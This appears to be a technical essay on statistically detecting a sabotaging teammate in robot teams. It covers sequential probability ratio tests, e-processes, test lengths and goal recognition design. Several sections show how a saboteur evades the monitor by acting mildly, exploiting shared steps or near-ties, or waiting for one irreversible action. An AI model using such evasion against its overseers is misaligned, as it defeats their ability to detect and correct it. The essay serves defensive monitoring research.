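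*Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) recommends a simpler remedy, which is to accuse at 1/α and clear at β. This keeps both error rates within their targets, because the proof above gives α′ ≤ (1−β′)/B ≤ 1/B = α and β′ ≤ A(1−α′) ≤ A = β. With targets of 5% and 20%, the observer would wait for three net harmful actions before accusing, and false accusations would fall to 1.5%. With the original targets of 1% and 5%, the thresholds on the sum barely move, from 4.55 to 4.61 and from −2.99 to −3.00, and the observer still accuses at four and clears at three.

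### Why no other test is faster in the simple case

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that any test whose two error rates are no higher than an SPRT's needs at least as many observations on average, both when H0 is true and when H1 is true.

By the theorem, no observer can decide faster on average than the SPRT, about either cooperative robots or saboteurs, without accepting more errors of some kind. Spending longer on cooperative robots therefore doesn't let an observer catch saboteurs sooner at the same error rates.

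The theorem has two conditions. First, both hypotheses must be fully specified, so that each gives an exact probability for every observation. Second, the observations must be independent and identically distributed, like repeated tosses of the same coin. A list of possible hostile rewards doesn't meet the first condition unless the observer combines them into one, and even then the second condition fails. The factory robot example meets the second condition only because every decision point in it is identical.

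A real teammate's actions meet neither requirement. They aren't identically distributed, because the robot faces different choices in different places. With a fragile crate, a cooperative robot might choose the helpful action 90% of the time and a saboteur 10%, so each action provides 2.20 nats of evidence. In an aisle where both routes are about equally good, the figures might be 55% and 45%, so each action provides only 0.20 nats. The actions aren't independent either, because where the robot goes now determines what it can do next.

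Fixed thresholds are then no longer the best possible rule, because they depend only on past evidence and the best stopping point also depends on what the robot will do next. Suppose the sum has just passed the threshold for an accusation. If the robot is about to pick up a fragile crate, waiting for one more action would probably be worthwhile, since a helpful action would lower the sum by more than two nats. If it is about to spend an hour in the aisle, the observer would learn almost nothing by waiting.

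The simple formulas for the length of the test also fail, because they divide the evidence needed for a verdict by the average evidence per action, which now varies from place to place. If the robot never leaves the aisle and the two routes are equally good, the sum stays the same and the test never ends.

### What survives when actions depend on the state

The limits on the error rates hold no matter how the teammate's actions depend on one another, because Wald's proof adds up the probabilities of whole histories. The observer only has to compute how probable each action was, in the state where the teammate took it, for a teammate working for the team and for one working against it.

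There is also a more general guarantee about false accusations. Consider the factor by which the next action will multiply the likelihood ratio. If the teammate is cooperative, the expected value of this factor in state s is

Σ P(a | s, H0) × [ P(a | s, H1) / P(a | s, H0) ] = Σ P(a | s, H1) = 1

where the sum runs over the available actions. For the factory robot, this is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × ¼ = 1. For the robot in the aisle, the possible factors are much closer to 1, but the average is the same. So if H0 is true, the expected value of the ratio after the next action is always equal to its present value, whatever state the robot is in and however it got there. A process with this property is a *martingale*.

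Under H0, the ratio starts at 1, can't go below zero and has no tendency to grow, so it is unlikely ever to become very large. The probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α, a result known as *Ville's inequality*. To see why, suppose the observer stops as soon as the ratio reaches 1/α. The expected value of the ratio when the observer stops is at most 1. If the ratio reached 1/α with a probability above α, that outcome alone would contribute more than α × 1/α = 1 to the expected value, which is impossible.

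An observer that accuses at a ratio of 100 will therefore accuse a cooperative teammate at most 1% of the time, even if it watches forever. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain this with a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against H0. The gambler's wealth is the likelihood ratio. If H0 is true, the bets are fair, so the gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 units.

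This is a stronger guarantee than an ordinary significance test gives. Suppose that after every action, the observer calculates the probability that a cooperative robot would have done at least this much harm, and accuses the robot if that probability is 5% or less. Each check has a false accusation rate of at most 5%, but every additional check is another chance for error, and the probability of a false accusation reaches 8.1% within the first ten actions. An observer that never stops checking will eventually accuse every cooperative robot. Scientists make the same mistake when they keep collecting data until a result is significant. Ramdas and colleagues cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to looking at their results before deciding whether to collect more data.

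Because the guarantee has no time limit, the observer doesn't need a lower threshold and can keep watching a robot that has behaved well. Removing the lower threshold in the factory example raises the false accusation rate only from 0.385% to 0.391%, and the outright saboteur can no longer escape by helping three times at the start. But the observer can then never clear a cooperative robot and stop watching it, which matters if watching takes a lot of resources.

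Ramdas and Wang prove that a second observer can take over the first one's ratio and multiply in its own evidence, even if it has since designed a different H1. Two observers who watched the same actions shouldn't multiply their ratios, because that would count the same evidence twice, but they can average them with weights they fixed beforehand.

### Does state-dependence rule out sequential tests?

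In a later paper, *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025) extend anomaly detection to continuous actions, such as the force a motor applies. They note that a teammate's action distribution depends on the state and changes over time, and conclude that existing sequential tests "cannot be applied directly".

A sequential test can control its error rates even when the action probabilities depend on the state. If the observer has the action probabilities under both hypotheses in every state, it can use the SPRT with the same thresholds and the same limits on its error rates. The textbook proof of optimality and formulas for the number of observations don't apply, however, because they assume a single distribution for each hypothesis.

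More seriously, this detector, like their earlier one, has no alternative hypothesis (H1), so the likelihood ratio has no numerator. The attack can also begin at any time, which the SPRT doesn't allow for. They therefore use CUSUM, a procedure for detecting a shift in the average of a series, and rely on experiments to show that it works even though their observations aren't independent.

An approximate version of the optimality theorem also holds for dependent data. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of the statistician T.L. Lai's work, describes his result that the SPRT is nearly optimal if the average log-likelihood ratio per observation settles quickly enough to a fixed value under each hypothesis. Nearly optimal means that the ratio of the SPRT's average length to the shortest possible approaches one as the target error rates shrink. *Nearly Optimum Properties of Certain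 Multi-Decision Sequential Rules* (Tartakovsky, 2024) extends this result to more than two hypotheses, which would allow an observer to tell apart several kinds of saboteur.

The condition is plausible for some teams. *Signal Recovery With Multistage Tests And Without Sparsity Constraints* (2022) gives the example of a finite Markov chain, a process that moves between a limited number of states with probabilities that depend only on the present state. A robot that goes round the same warehouse all day is roughly such a process if it and its teammates all follow fixed policies. It will visit the fragile crates and the ambiguous aisle in stable proportions, so the evidence per action has a long-run average. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* (2026) proves a lower limit on the length of such tests that holds at any error rate, and gives a test that approaches this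 limit as errors become rare.

These theorems apply in the long run, so they don't help much if the episode ends after fifty actions or the robot does something irreversible in the first minute. The limit on false accusations, however, holds from the first action.

### Testing without a stated adversary

The martingale argument doesn't require H1 to describe any real saboteur. The factor for the next action has an expected value of 1 under H0 as long as the numerator is a proper set of probabilities that the observer fixed before seeing the action.

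The observer could even learn the numerator as it goes along. Ramdas and colleagues call this the *plug-in method*. In the factory, the observer might predict that the next action will be harmful with probability

(harmful actions so far + 1) / (all actions so far + 2)

The added constants keep the prediction away from zero and one. If H1 gave an action zero probability and the teammate then took it, the likelihood ratio would drop to zero and stay there.

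For the eight actions in the table, this method produces a ratio of 97, compared with 256 for an observer that had correctly specified the outright saboteur. The ratio of 97 is just below the threshold of 100, and one more harmful action would raise it to 339, so the observer loses only a little time by not knowing what the saboteur wants.

However, the accusation is now like an anomaly detector's alarm and shows only that the robot doesn't behave as H0 predicts. This observer would accuse even a robot that never makes a mistake after 37 helpful actions in a row, because under H0 one action in five is harmful. The observer can avoid this by never letting its predicted probability of harm drop below 0.2. But it still couldn't distinguish a saboteur from a robot with a worn gripper, so it should state an opposed reward if it can.

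A weighted list of opposed rewards is a good compromise. It leaves the limit on false accusations intact, because the weighted average is still a probability distribution. The limit on misses becomes weaker, because it applies to the average over the list. The miss rate for a saboteur pursuing a reward with weight w can be as high as β/w. With two equally weighted rewards and a β of 5%, this is 10%.

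### When the cooperative model is wrong

The guarantee about false accusations depends entirely on H0. If the observer's probabilities for a cooperative teammate are wrong, the ratio is no longer a martingale when the teammate is cooperative, so Ville's inequality doesn't apply.

The cooperative robot with the worn gripper helps only 60% of the time, so its average factor in the test for an outright saboteur is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × ¼ = 1.75, when it should be 1. With the usual thresholds of four and three, the observer accuses this robot 14.8% of the time, although its target false accusation rate was 1%.

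The observer can protect the robot from a false accusation by expanding H0 from a single cooperative policy to several, perhaps one for each plausible state of the gripper. The observer keeps a separate likelihood ratio against each policy and accuses only when the smallest ratio reaches 1/α. If one of these policies is the true one, the ratio against it has at most a probability α of ever reaching 1/α. The smallest ratio is never larger than that one, so the probability of a false accusation is also at most α.

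Statisticians call the smallest ratio an *e-process*. An *e-value* is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if H0 is true. An e-process is a running series of e-values that keeps this property whenever the observer chooses to stop. The likelihood ratio for a single H0 is the simplest example. Most of the recent work that Ramdas and colleagues survey deals with cases where H0 covers many possibilities, as it would for almost any real teammate.

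The extra protection makes the test slower. After the eight actions in the table, the likelihood ratio of the outright saboteur to the normal cooperative robot is 256, but the ratio to the worn robot is only 2⁶/3² = 7.1, because the worn robot also does harm fairly often. An observer that considers both kinds of cooperative robot possible would therefore keep watching. If H0 includes a cooperative robot so clumsy that it acts exactly like the saboteur, the ratio between those two stays at 1 and the observer can never accuse anyone.

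### Thresholds on the probability of sabotage

Many people would find it more natural to ask how probable it is that the robot is a saboteur, and to accuse it when that probability is high enough. This turns out to be the same rule with a different starting point. By Bayes' rule,

ln(odds of sabotage now) = ln(odds of sabotage at the start) + sum of log-likelihood ratios

The observer can start the sum at the log of the prior odds instead of zero and leave everything else unchanged. To accuse a teammate once the probability that they are working against the team reaches c, the observer sets the upper threshold at ln(c/(1−c)).

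If one robot in a hundred is compromised, the sum starts at ln(1/99) = −4.60. An observer that wants to be 95% sure makes an accusation when the sum reaches ln 19 = 2.94. The robot's actions must therefore add 7.54 nats, which takes six net harmful actions when they are scored against the behavior of an outright saboteur. If half of all robots were compromised, the sum would start at zero and three net harmful actions would be enough.

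Setting a threshold by its error rates does not fix the probability that an accused robot is a saboteur, which also depends on how common saboteurs are. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the observer accuses at a likelihood ratio of 256. If one robot in a hundred is compromised, the odds of sabotage are then 256 to 99, so the probability that the accused robot is a saboteur is only 72%. The observer accuses just 0.38% of cooperative robots, but they outnumber saboteurs 99 to 1, so more than a quarter of accusations are false.

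If an observer uses a threshold of 95%, fewer than 5% of its accusations will be false, however often it checks, but only if the prior and both models are right. If the prior is wrong, that share can exceed 5%. Ville's inequality still limits the fraction of cooperative robots that the observer accuses, because the inequality doesn't involve the prior. With a prior of one in a hundred, a threshold of 95% requires a likelihood ratio of at least 19 × 99 = 1,881, so the observer will accuse at most one cooperative robot in 1,881, whatever the true number of saboteurs.

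## How many actions does a verdict take?

The SPRT stops when the summed evidence reaches a threshold, so its average length depends on how far away the thresholds are and how fast the evidence builds up. Wald's identity relates these quantities, giving the expected number of actions and a minimum for every other test.

### Wald's identity

Suppose an observer adds up independent terms that all have the same average, and stops at a moment that depends only on the terms so far. If the average number of terms is finite, *Wald's identity* says that

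average final sum = average number of terms × average term

This is because the nth action adds a term to the sum only if the test is still running when the teammate takes it. That depends on earlier actions, which don't help predict the size of the next term. The nth action's average contribution is therefore the average term multiplied by the probability that the test gets that far. Adding up those probabilities over every n gives the average number of actions.

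Here each term is a log-likelihood ratio. If the teammate is adversarial, the average term is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*

KL(H1, H0) = Σ P(a | H1) × ln [ P(a | H1) / P(a | H0) ]

where the sum runs over the available actions. For the outright saboteur, this is 0.8 × 1.386 − 0.2 × 1.386 = 0.832 nats per action.

The average final sum comes from the thresholds, which are 4.554 and −2.986 for α = 0.01 and β = 0.05. If the test ends exactly on a threshold and has exactly its target error rates, a saboteur's sum ends at the upper one 95% of the time:

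0.95 × 4.554 − 0.05 × 2.986 = 4.18 nats

Dividing by 0.832 gives 5.0 actions. A cooperative robot's sum ends at the lower threshold 99% of the time, so its average final sum is −2.91 nats. Each of its actions subtracts 0.832 nats on average, so a verdict takes an average of 3.5 actions.

TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)* gives the same formula and notes that it ignores overshoot. In the factory, the observer actually stops at four net harmful actions or three net helpful ones. An outright saboteur averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 net harmful actions per step and ends at 3.89 on average, so the true average before a verdict is 3.89/0.6 = 6.5 actions. For the cooperative robot, it is 2.97/0.6 = 5.0 actions.

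Overshoot matters this much because the thresholds are only a few steps from zero. In *Sequential Probability Ratio Test for the detection of a single electron spin*, where a typical test ran for thousands of very noisy samples, Wald's approximation was only slightly too low. In the factory, using the test's actual error rates in the formula instead of the targets gives exactly 6.5.

### Why accusing and clearing take different times

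For the outright saboteur, the two averages differ only because the thresholds do. For the partial saboteur, the average evidence per action also depends on which hypothesis is true. A harmful action adds 1.099 nats and a helpful one subtracts 0.693, but the two kinds of robot take these actions in different proportions:

KL(H1, H0) = 0.6 × 1.099 − 0.4 × 0.693 = 0.382

KL(H0, H1) = 0.8 × 0.693 − 0.2 × 1.099 = 0.335

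KL(H1, H0) determines how long it takes to accuse a saboteur, and KL(H0, H1) determines how long it takes to clear a cooperative robot. The formula gives 4.18/0.382 = 10.9 actions for the partial saboteur and 2.91/0.335 = 8.7 for the cooperative robot. Overshoot increases both numbers.

The asymmetry can be much larger. Suppose a cooperative robot drops a crate once in a thousand lifts and a saboteur drops one in ten. A single drop is strong evidence of sabotage, but a safe lift is weak evidence of cooperation because saboteurs also lift safely most of the time. KL(H1, H0) is 0.367 nats per lift and KL(H0, H1) is 0.100, so evidence accumulates nearly four times as fast against a saboteur as in favour of a cooperative robot.

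Cutting the false accusation rate takes relatively few extra actions. Dividing α by ten raises the upper threshold by ln 10 = 2.30 nats, so accusing an outright saboteur takes about 2.8 more actions and accusing a partial one takes about 6.0 more. The average over all tests rises slightly less, by 2.6 and 5.7 actions, because a few saboteurs' tests still end at the lower threshold. In the exact walk, going from 1% to 0.1% raises the accusation threshold from four net harmful actions to five and adds only 1.6 actions, because a threshold of four was already stricter than the 1% rate required.

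Making the saboteur milder lengthens the test far more. When two policies are close, the KL divergence between them shrinks roughly with the square of the difference between their probabilities, so halving the difference makes the test about four times as long.

| Saboteur's probability of harm | KL(H1, H0) in nats | Actions by the formula | Harmful actions beyond a cooperative robot's |
|---|---|---|---|
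| 0.80 | 0.832 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.60 | 0.382 | 10.9 | 4.4 |
| 0.30 | 0.0282 | 148 | 14.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.00738 | 566 | 28.3 |

The cooperative robot harms with probability 0.2 throughout. The last column multiplies the length of the test by the saboteur's extra probability of harm. A mild saboteur does less damage per action but more in total, because the test takes so much longer to end.

### Why no test can beat five actions

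The figure of 5.0 is approximate for the SPRT, but it is a strict minimum for any test that keeps α at 1% and β at 5%, whatever its stopping rule.

Wald's identity applies to any stopping rule, so it's enough to show that a saboteur's average final sum must be at least 4.18 nats. Consider all the histories that end in an accusation. Under H1 they have a total probability of 1−β, and under H0 a total probability of α. If we average the inverse likelihood ratio, P(history | H0)/P(history | H1), over these histories as a saboteur would produce them, the result is α/(1−β). The average of a logarithm can't exceed the logarithm of the average, so the average evidence in an accusing history is at least ln((1−β)/α). By the same reasoning, the average in a clearing history is at least ln(β/(1−α)). Weighting the two by how often they occur gives

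average number of actions × KL(H1, H0) ≥ (1−β) ln((1−β)/α) + β ln(β/(1−α))

The right-hand side is again 4.18 nats, and smaller error rates only increase it. So no test can average fewer than 5.0 actions against an outright saboteur, or 10.9 against a partial one. Swapping the hypotheses gives minimums of 3.5 and 8.7 for a cooperative robot. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, proved a version of this bound for an experimenter who can also choose which of several sources to sample next.

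This inequality gives a number the observer can calculate before designing any test, whereas Wald and Wolfowitz's theorem compares other tests with the SPRT.

*On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) studies observers that never clear anyone and are certain to accuse every saboteur eventually. Such an observer needs at least ln(1/α)/KL actions on average, which is 5.5 for the outright saboteur. The exact walk takes 4/0.6 = 6.7, so removing the lower threshold lengthens the test very little when the teammate is a saboteur.

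Their result also covers an H0 that contains several cooperative policies. The KL in the formula then becomes the smallest divergence from the saboteur to any of them. Suppose H0 includes the normal robot and the robot with the worn gripper, which helps 60% of the time. The worn robot is closer to the saboteur, at 0.335 nats, so protecting it from false accusations raises the minimum from 5.5 actions to 13.8, even when the suspect is an outright saboteur. Agrawal and colleagues assume independent and identically distributed observations, so their result doesn't directly apply to a robot whose choices change from place to place.

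### Compared with a test of fixed length

The shortest fixed-length test that meets both targets takes ten actions and accuses the robot if at least six are harmful. Nine actions are too few, because accusing at five harmful actions would wrongly accuse 2.0% of cooperative robots, and waiting for six would miss 8.6% of saboteurs. The shortest such test against the partial saboteur takes 23 actions.

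Part of the SPRT's advantage comes from not watching actions that can't change the verdict. An observer running the ten-action test could also stop after seeing six harmful actions or five helpful ones, because the verdict is then settled. That would cut the average to 7.4 actions for a saboteur and 6.2 for a cooperative robot. The SPRT still needs fewer actions, averaging 6.5 and 5.0, and makes fewer errors. A fixed-length test would need 14 actions to match the SPRT's actual error rates.

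The gap between the two tests widens as the observer demands lower error rates. In a long fixed-length test that accuses by majority, each extra action multiplies both error rates by about 2 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.8. In the SPRT, each extra action on average multiplies them by about exp(−0.832) = 0.44. At very low error rates, the SPRT therefore needs about 27% as many actions as the fixed-length test.

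The reason, according to *On Error Exponents of Almost-Fixed-Length Channel Codes and Hypothesis Tests* (2020), is that a fixed-length test can make one error probability shrink as fast as possible only by holding the other constant, while a sequential test can make both shrink at their best rates at once. *Second-Order Asymptotics of Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Li and Tan, 2020) gives these rates as KL(H1, H0) for false accusations and KL(H0, H1) for misses, where KL is the KL divergence.

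In practice an observer shouldn't expect savings that large. In the smooth model that Doerks and colleagues analysed, a 70% saving requires both error rates to be about two in ten million. The percentage saved in their model doesn't depend on how hard the hypotheses are to tell apart, because harder problems lengthen both kinds of test by the same factor.

### The spread around the average

The test takes 6.5 actions on average, but its length varies widely. When the robot is an outright saboteur, the test ends within four actions 42% of the time, usually because the first four actions are all harmful. It ends within six actions 68% of the time and within ten 91% of the time. After that, the proportion of tests still running roughly halves with every two actions. About 1% last longer than 16 actions.

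A teammate that fits neither hypothesis can make the test run longer. A robot that helps or harms at random adds nothing to the sum on average, so the formula would divide by zero. Wald's *Some Improvements in Setting Limits for the Expected Number of Observations* (1946) notes that his earlier limits were of little practical value when the average term is near zero, and derives better ones. In the factory example, the square of the net count grows by exactly one per action on average, and its average at the end of the test is 12. The random robot therefore takes 12 actions on average, more than the fixed-length test takes. A partial saboteur takes 11.2 actions on average in a test designed for an outright saboteur, and the observer wrongly clears it 25% of the time. *Fading Boundaries* (2020) attributes this sensitivity to the SPRT's lack of a maximum length.

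### When the episode ends first

A real episode may end while the sum is still between the thresholds. The observer can then force a verdict or report that the test was inconclusive.

Suppose the episode ends after ten actions, and an observer that hasn't reached a threshold by then accuses the robot if harmful actions outnumber helpful ones and clears it otherwise. At that point, 8.8% of tests of saboteurs and 6.2% of tests of cooperative robots are still undecided. The forced verdicts raise the false accusation rate from 0.38% to 0.76% and the miss rate from 1.6% to 3.8%, so both stay within their targets. Wald's method, set out in *Sequential Analysis Techniques for Correlation Studies in Particle Astronomy* (2007), bounds each error rate by adding the probability of an undecided sum on the wrong side of zero to the error rate of the unlimited test. Here the bounds are 0.79% and 3.9%,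 just above the actual rates.

All of the tests below keep false accusations under 1% and misses under 5% for the outright saboteur.

| Test | Average actions if adversarial | Average actions if cooperative | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum for any test | 5.0 | 3.5 | – |
| SPRT with a ten-action deadline | 6.1 | 4.8 | 10 |
| SPRT | 6.5 | 5.0 | none |
| Fixed length, stopping once settled | 7.4 | 6.2 | 10 |
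| Fixed length | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The deadline makes the SPRT slightly faster and less accurate. In this example, the observer always finishes by the tenth action, as with the fixed-length test, but usually finishes much earlier. By TU Berlin's rule of thumb, a deadline has little effect if it is at least twice the average length under H1, or 13 actions here.

If the episode has only five actions, forcing a verdict amounts to taking a majority vote, and both error rates are 5.8%. No rule can meet the targets with so little data. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), which is about online product experiments, instead lets a test end inconclusively when it reaches its maximum length. This never adds a false accusation, but after five actions it would leave 58% of saboteurs and 24% of cooperative robots without a verdict, and the team would still have to decide what to do with them.

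### Does greater harm mean faster detection?

A softmax teammate with a fixed κ that repeatedly faces the same two options generally can't do serious damage without revealing that it is working against the team. The evidence per action is κ times the Q-gap, multiplied by the difference between the two robots' probabilities of helping. For the outright saboteur, this is 1.386 × 0.6 = 0.832, and both factors grow as the choice matters more.

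Many teammates won't follow that model, so a guarantee should hold for any policy. When the action probabilities depend on the state, the total evidence is measured by the KL divergence summed over the states the teammate visits. The argument for the minimum still holds, so a test with error rates of 1% and 5% needs a total of at least 4.18 nats on average from a saboteur, however many actions that takes. The guarantee therefore depends on how much total evidence a given amount of harm must produce.

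Kazari and Dán have a result that seems to answer this. Their Proposition 3.2 compares two policies for the same agent while its teammates keep to their normal behaviour. Let V₁ and V₂ be the team's expected discounted reward under each policy, with every reward between −1 and 1. The proposition states that

average KL over states ≥ ((1−γ)²/2) × (V₁ − V₂)²

where the average weights each state by how often the agent visits it under the first policy, with later visits discounted. They state it for two adversarial policies, but the proof works just as well if one of them is cooperative.

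The meaning of the result depends on whether the weights add up to one. If they do, the left-hand side is an average per action, and the total over a long episode would be many times larger. If they add up to 1/(1−γ), the left-hand side is the total for the whole episode. The two readings differ by a factor of 100 with the discount of 0.99 that Kazari and Dán use in their experiments.

The proof in the paper's appendix scales the weights in two inconsistent ways. It starts from a standard formula for the difference in value but leaves out a factor of 1/(1−γ), which is correct only if the weights add up to 1/(1−γ). A later step moves a square root outside the average, in a form that is valid only if the weights add up to one. Another result in the paper, on training the adversary, uses weights that add up to one.

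The bound does hold for the total. The following derivation is the present author's own and doesn't appear in Kazari and Dán's paper.

1. Imagine that after every action the episode continues with probability γ and otherwise ends. The agent then gets to take action t, counting from zero, with probability γᵗ.
2. The expected reward on the last action of such an episode is (1−γ)V.
3. *Pinsker's inequality* implies that if a quantity always lies between −1 and 1, its averages under two distributions can differ by at most √(2 × KL), where KL is the divergence between the distributions. Applied to the last reward, this gives (1−γ)|V₁ − V₂| ≤ √(2 × KL of the whole history).
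4. Everything in the history except the agent's own choices has the same probability under both policies and cancels. The KL of the whole history is therefore the sum, over all t, of γᵗ times the average KL at action t.
5. Squaring both sides gives: discounted total KL ≥ ((1−γ)²/2) × (V₁ − V₂)².

This is Kazari and Dán's inequality with a total on the left. To get the average per action, we multiply the right-hand side by another factor of 1−γ.

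An example shows why the stronger, per-action reading fails. Suppose a robot's first action decides which of two trucks the team loads for the rest of the shift. The team earns 1 at every step if it loads the right truck and −1 if it loads the wrong one. The labels are hard to read, so a cooperative robot picks the right truck 55% of the time and a saboteur picks it 45% of the time. After that choice, both kinds of robot behave identically.

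The average reward per step is then 0.1 with the cooperative robot and −0.1 with the saboteur, so the normalised value gap, (1−γ)|V₁ − V₂|, is 0.2. The bound guarantees a total of at least 0.2²/2 = 0.02 nats. This is almost exact, since the first action supplies 0.0201 nats on average and later actions supply none. As a bound on the average per action, 0.02 would be about 100 times too high, because a discount of 0.99 gives the first action only one hundredth of the weight.

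In the same example, a saboteur can do great harm while leaving little evidence. Suppose the cooperative robot picks the right truck 80% of the time and the saboteur 20%. The saboteur lowers the average reward per step from 0.6 to −0.6, but its one meaningful action provides only 0.832 nats of evidence on average. Watching the rest of the shift adds no evidence, so the likelihood ratio cannot rise above 4 in that shift, and an accusation requires 95. If the same robot came back every day with the same objective, the observer would need 6.5 shifts on average to reach a verdict. The partial saboteur makes a fresh choice at every delivery, so it might be easier to catch even if it did much less damage in a shift.

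This example depends on the robot being unreliable at its most important choice. A softmax robot with the usual κ would almost never pick the wrong truck by mistake because the stakes are so high, so a wrong choice would be overwhelming evidence of sabotage. But κ could realistically be low at a particular decision if the labels are hard to read.

For realistic amounts of harm, the guarantee is too weak to use. A normalised gap of 0.2 guarantees 0.02 nats out of the 4.18 that a verdict needs. Even the largest possible gap, 2, guarantees only 2 nats by this formula, although Pinsker's inequality is loose for gaps that large. In Kazari and Dán's foraging task, the worst adversary lowers the team's value from 0.55 to 0.30. With their discount factor of 0.99, this drop guarantees about three millionths of a nat. The adversaries in that task may well reveal far more, but the size of the harm alone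 doesn't guarantee it.

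## Why do early actions reveal so little, and what can the team do about it?

The average of 6.5 actions for an outright saboteur applies only if every action is a real choice between helping and harming. Much of a robot's work doesn't involve that choice. It may spend the first minutes of a job on things that a cooperative robot and a saboteur would both do, so the observer's sum hardly changes during that time.

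### Shared steps and near-ties

Both objectives often require the same first steps. A robot has to fetch a part before it can either deliver it or drop it down a stairwell. Both kinds of robot are almost certain to head for the store, so each step has a log-likelihood ratio close to ln 1 = 0. Viewers of the maze animations had the same problem until Large made its revealing move.

The reward in H1 determines how many steps the two robots share. A saboteur that only wants deliveries to fail could refuse to move, which would give it away immediately, but one that gains more from a broken part than from a missing one has to fetch the part first.

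Actions can also be ambiguous because the options are worth almost the same. In the aisle where a cooperative robot takes the better route 55% of the time and a saboteur 45%, both choose almost at random. The KL divergence between their policies is 0.1 × ln(55/45) = 0.020 nats per action. Reaching a verdict with error rates of 1% and 5% therefore takes at least 208 actions on average, compared with 5.0 at the junction.

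Waiting through shared steps usually harms the team less than waiting through near-ties. A saboteur that fetches a part properly is doing the team's work, while in a near-tie, as in the aisle, it does a little damage all the time. But if the first step where a saboteur would act differently is also irreversible, the observer gets no warning. For example, a robot that behaves perfectly until it reaches the stairwell reveals its objective only when it drops the part.

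### How much longer the test takes

Suppose the robot takes eight shared steps, and after that every action is a choice between helping and harming. The sum is still zero after the eighth step, and the test then runs as it did before. Testing an outright saboteur takes an average of 8 + 6.5 = 14.5 actions, and testing a cooperative robot takes an average of 13.0.

Shared steps multiply the delay when they repeat before every choice. If the robot has to fetch, lift and carry each part before it picks a bay, only every fourth action is informative. The observer still needs 6.5 choices on average, which now take about 26 actions.

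An impatient observer might lower its thresholds so that it needs to see fewer choices, but the eight steps before those choices would remain.

| Net harmful actions to accuse / net helpful actions to clear | False accusations | Misses | Average actions against a saboteur | With eight shared steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 3 | 0.38% | 1.6% | 6.5 | 14.5 |
| 2 / 2 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 2.9 | 10.9 |
| 1 / 1 | 20% | 20% | 1 | 9 |

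Even an observer that accepts a 20% error rate has to wait for the ninth action, because the sum stays at zero until then and can't reach a threshold above or below it. An observer that decides during the shared steps is guessing. It accuses both kinds of robot with the same probability, so its two error rates add up to 100%.

Shared steps are a serious problem when the episode is short. If the limit is ten actions and eight of them are shared, the observer sees only two choices. If it accuses only when both are harmful, it misses 36% of saboteurs, but if it accuses when at least one is harmful, it wrongly accuses 36% of cooperative robots.

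### Worst-case distinctiveness

Before any agent acts, a designer can work out how long a task lets an agent hide its goal. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) introduced a measure of this called *worst-case distinctiveness* (wcd). It is the length of the longest sequence of actions that begins both a shortest plan to one goal and a shortest plan to a different goal. Once an agent has taken more actions than that, an observer that saw them all knows its goal.

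The definition assumes that agents take the shortest routes, that each action always has the same outcome, and that the observer sees everything. One example is an airport hall where passengers walk to either domestic or international gates. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (Pozanco, Fraga Pereira and Borrajo, 2024) describes a similar layout using coordinates, which a factory robot can also use.

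The robot starts at column 2, row 0, and moves one cell at a time. The correct bay is at (0,4) and the wrong bay is at (4,4), so either trip takes at least six steps, two sideways and four up. On a shortest route, the robot steps left only if it is going to the correct bay and right only if it is going to the wrong one, but it steps up in both cases. It can therefore take four steps up before it has to turn and reveal its destination, so the worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) is 4.

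Keren and colleagues show that when there are more than two goals, the wcd is the largest wcd of any pair of goals. To test a teammate, the designer can consider only pairs with one cooperative goal and one hostile goal, because the observer doesn't need to tell which of two acts of sabotage the robot is planning.

### What the worst case leaves out

The wcd doesn't account for how likely the worst case is. If a robot on a shortest route chooses randomly between up and sideways whenever they are equally good, it goes up four times in a row only one time in sixteen. Half of all trips reveal the goal on the first step, and the average number of ambiguous steps is 0.94.

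Expected KL divergence takes these probabilities into account and also works for robots that make mistakes. Suppose each step reduces the reward by one unit, and the robot has the usual κ of 0.693. At the start, moving right takes a cooperative robot away from the correct bay and adds two steps to its route, so this move is a quarter as probable as each of the others. The cooperative robot goes up or left with probability 4/9 each and right with probability 1/9. For the saboteur, the probabilities of left and right are swapped. Going up provides no evidence, and the KL divergence of the first step is (4/9 − 1/9) × ln 4 = 0.46 nats. The observer can therefore expect some evidence from the first step, even though the wcd is 4.

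An action can also be compatible with both goals but more likely under one of them. If the wrong bay is moved to (2,4), straight ahead of the robot, the wcd is still 4, because going up four times can begin a shortest route to either bay. But a saboteur that takes shortest routes now always goes up, while a cooperative robot goes up only half the time. Four steps up therefore provide ln 16 = 2.77 nats of evidence for sabotage, more than half the amount needed for an accusation.

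The wcd also leaves out how often the robot makes a real choice. The robot in the example fetches, lifts and carries before it picks a bay. If a new procedure made it pick the bay first, the initial run of ambiguous actions would drop from three to zero. But the average test would only shorten from 26 actions to 23, because the observer would still need an average of 6.5 choices, and they would still come four actions apart.

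Sometimes a designer can shorten some ambiguous routes but not the longest, and the wcd doesn't reflect that improvement. *New Metrics and Algorithms for Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems* (Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh, 2017) therefore proposes *expected-case distinctiveness*, which weights the path to each goal by the prior probability that the agent is pursuing it.

### Teammates that take detours

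An agent that behaves suboptimally can hide its goal for longer. In the airport example in *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019), allowing agents up to two steps more than necessary raises the worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) from 4 to 6, because an agent can walk to the far wall, step aside and step back before it turns towards its gate.

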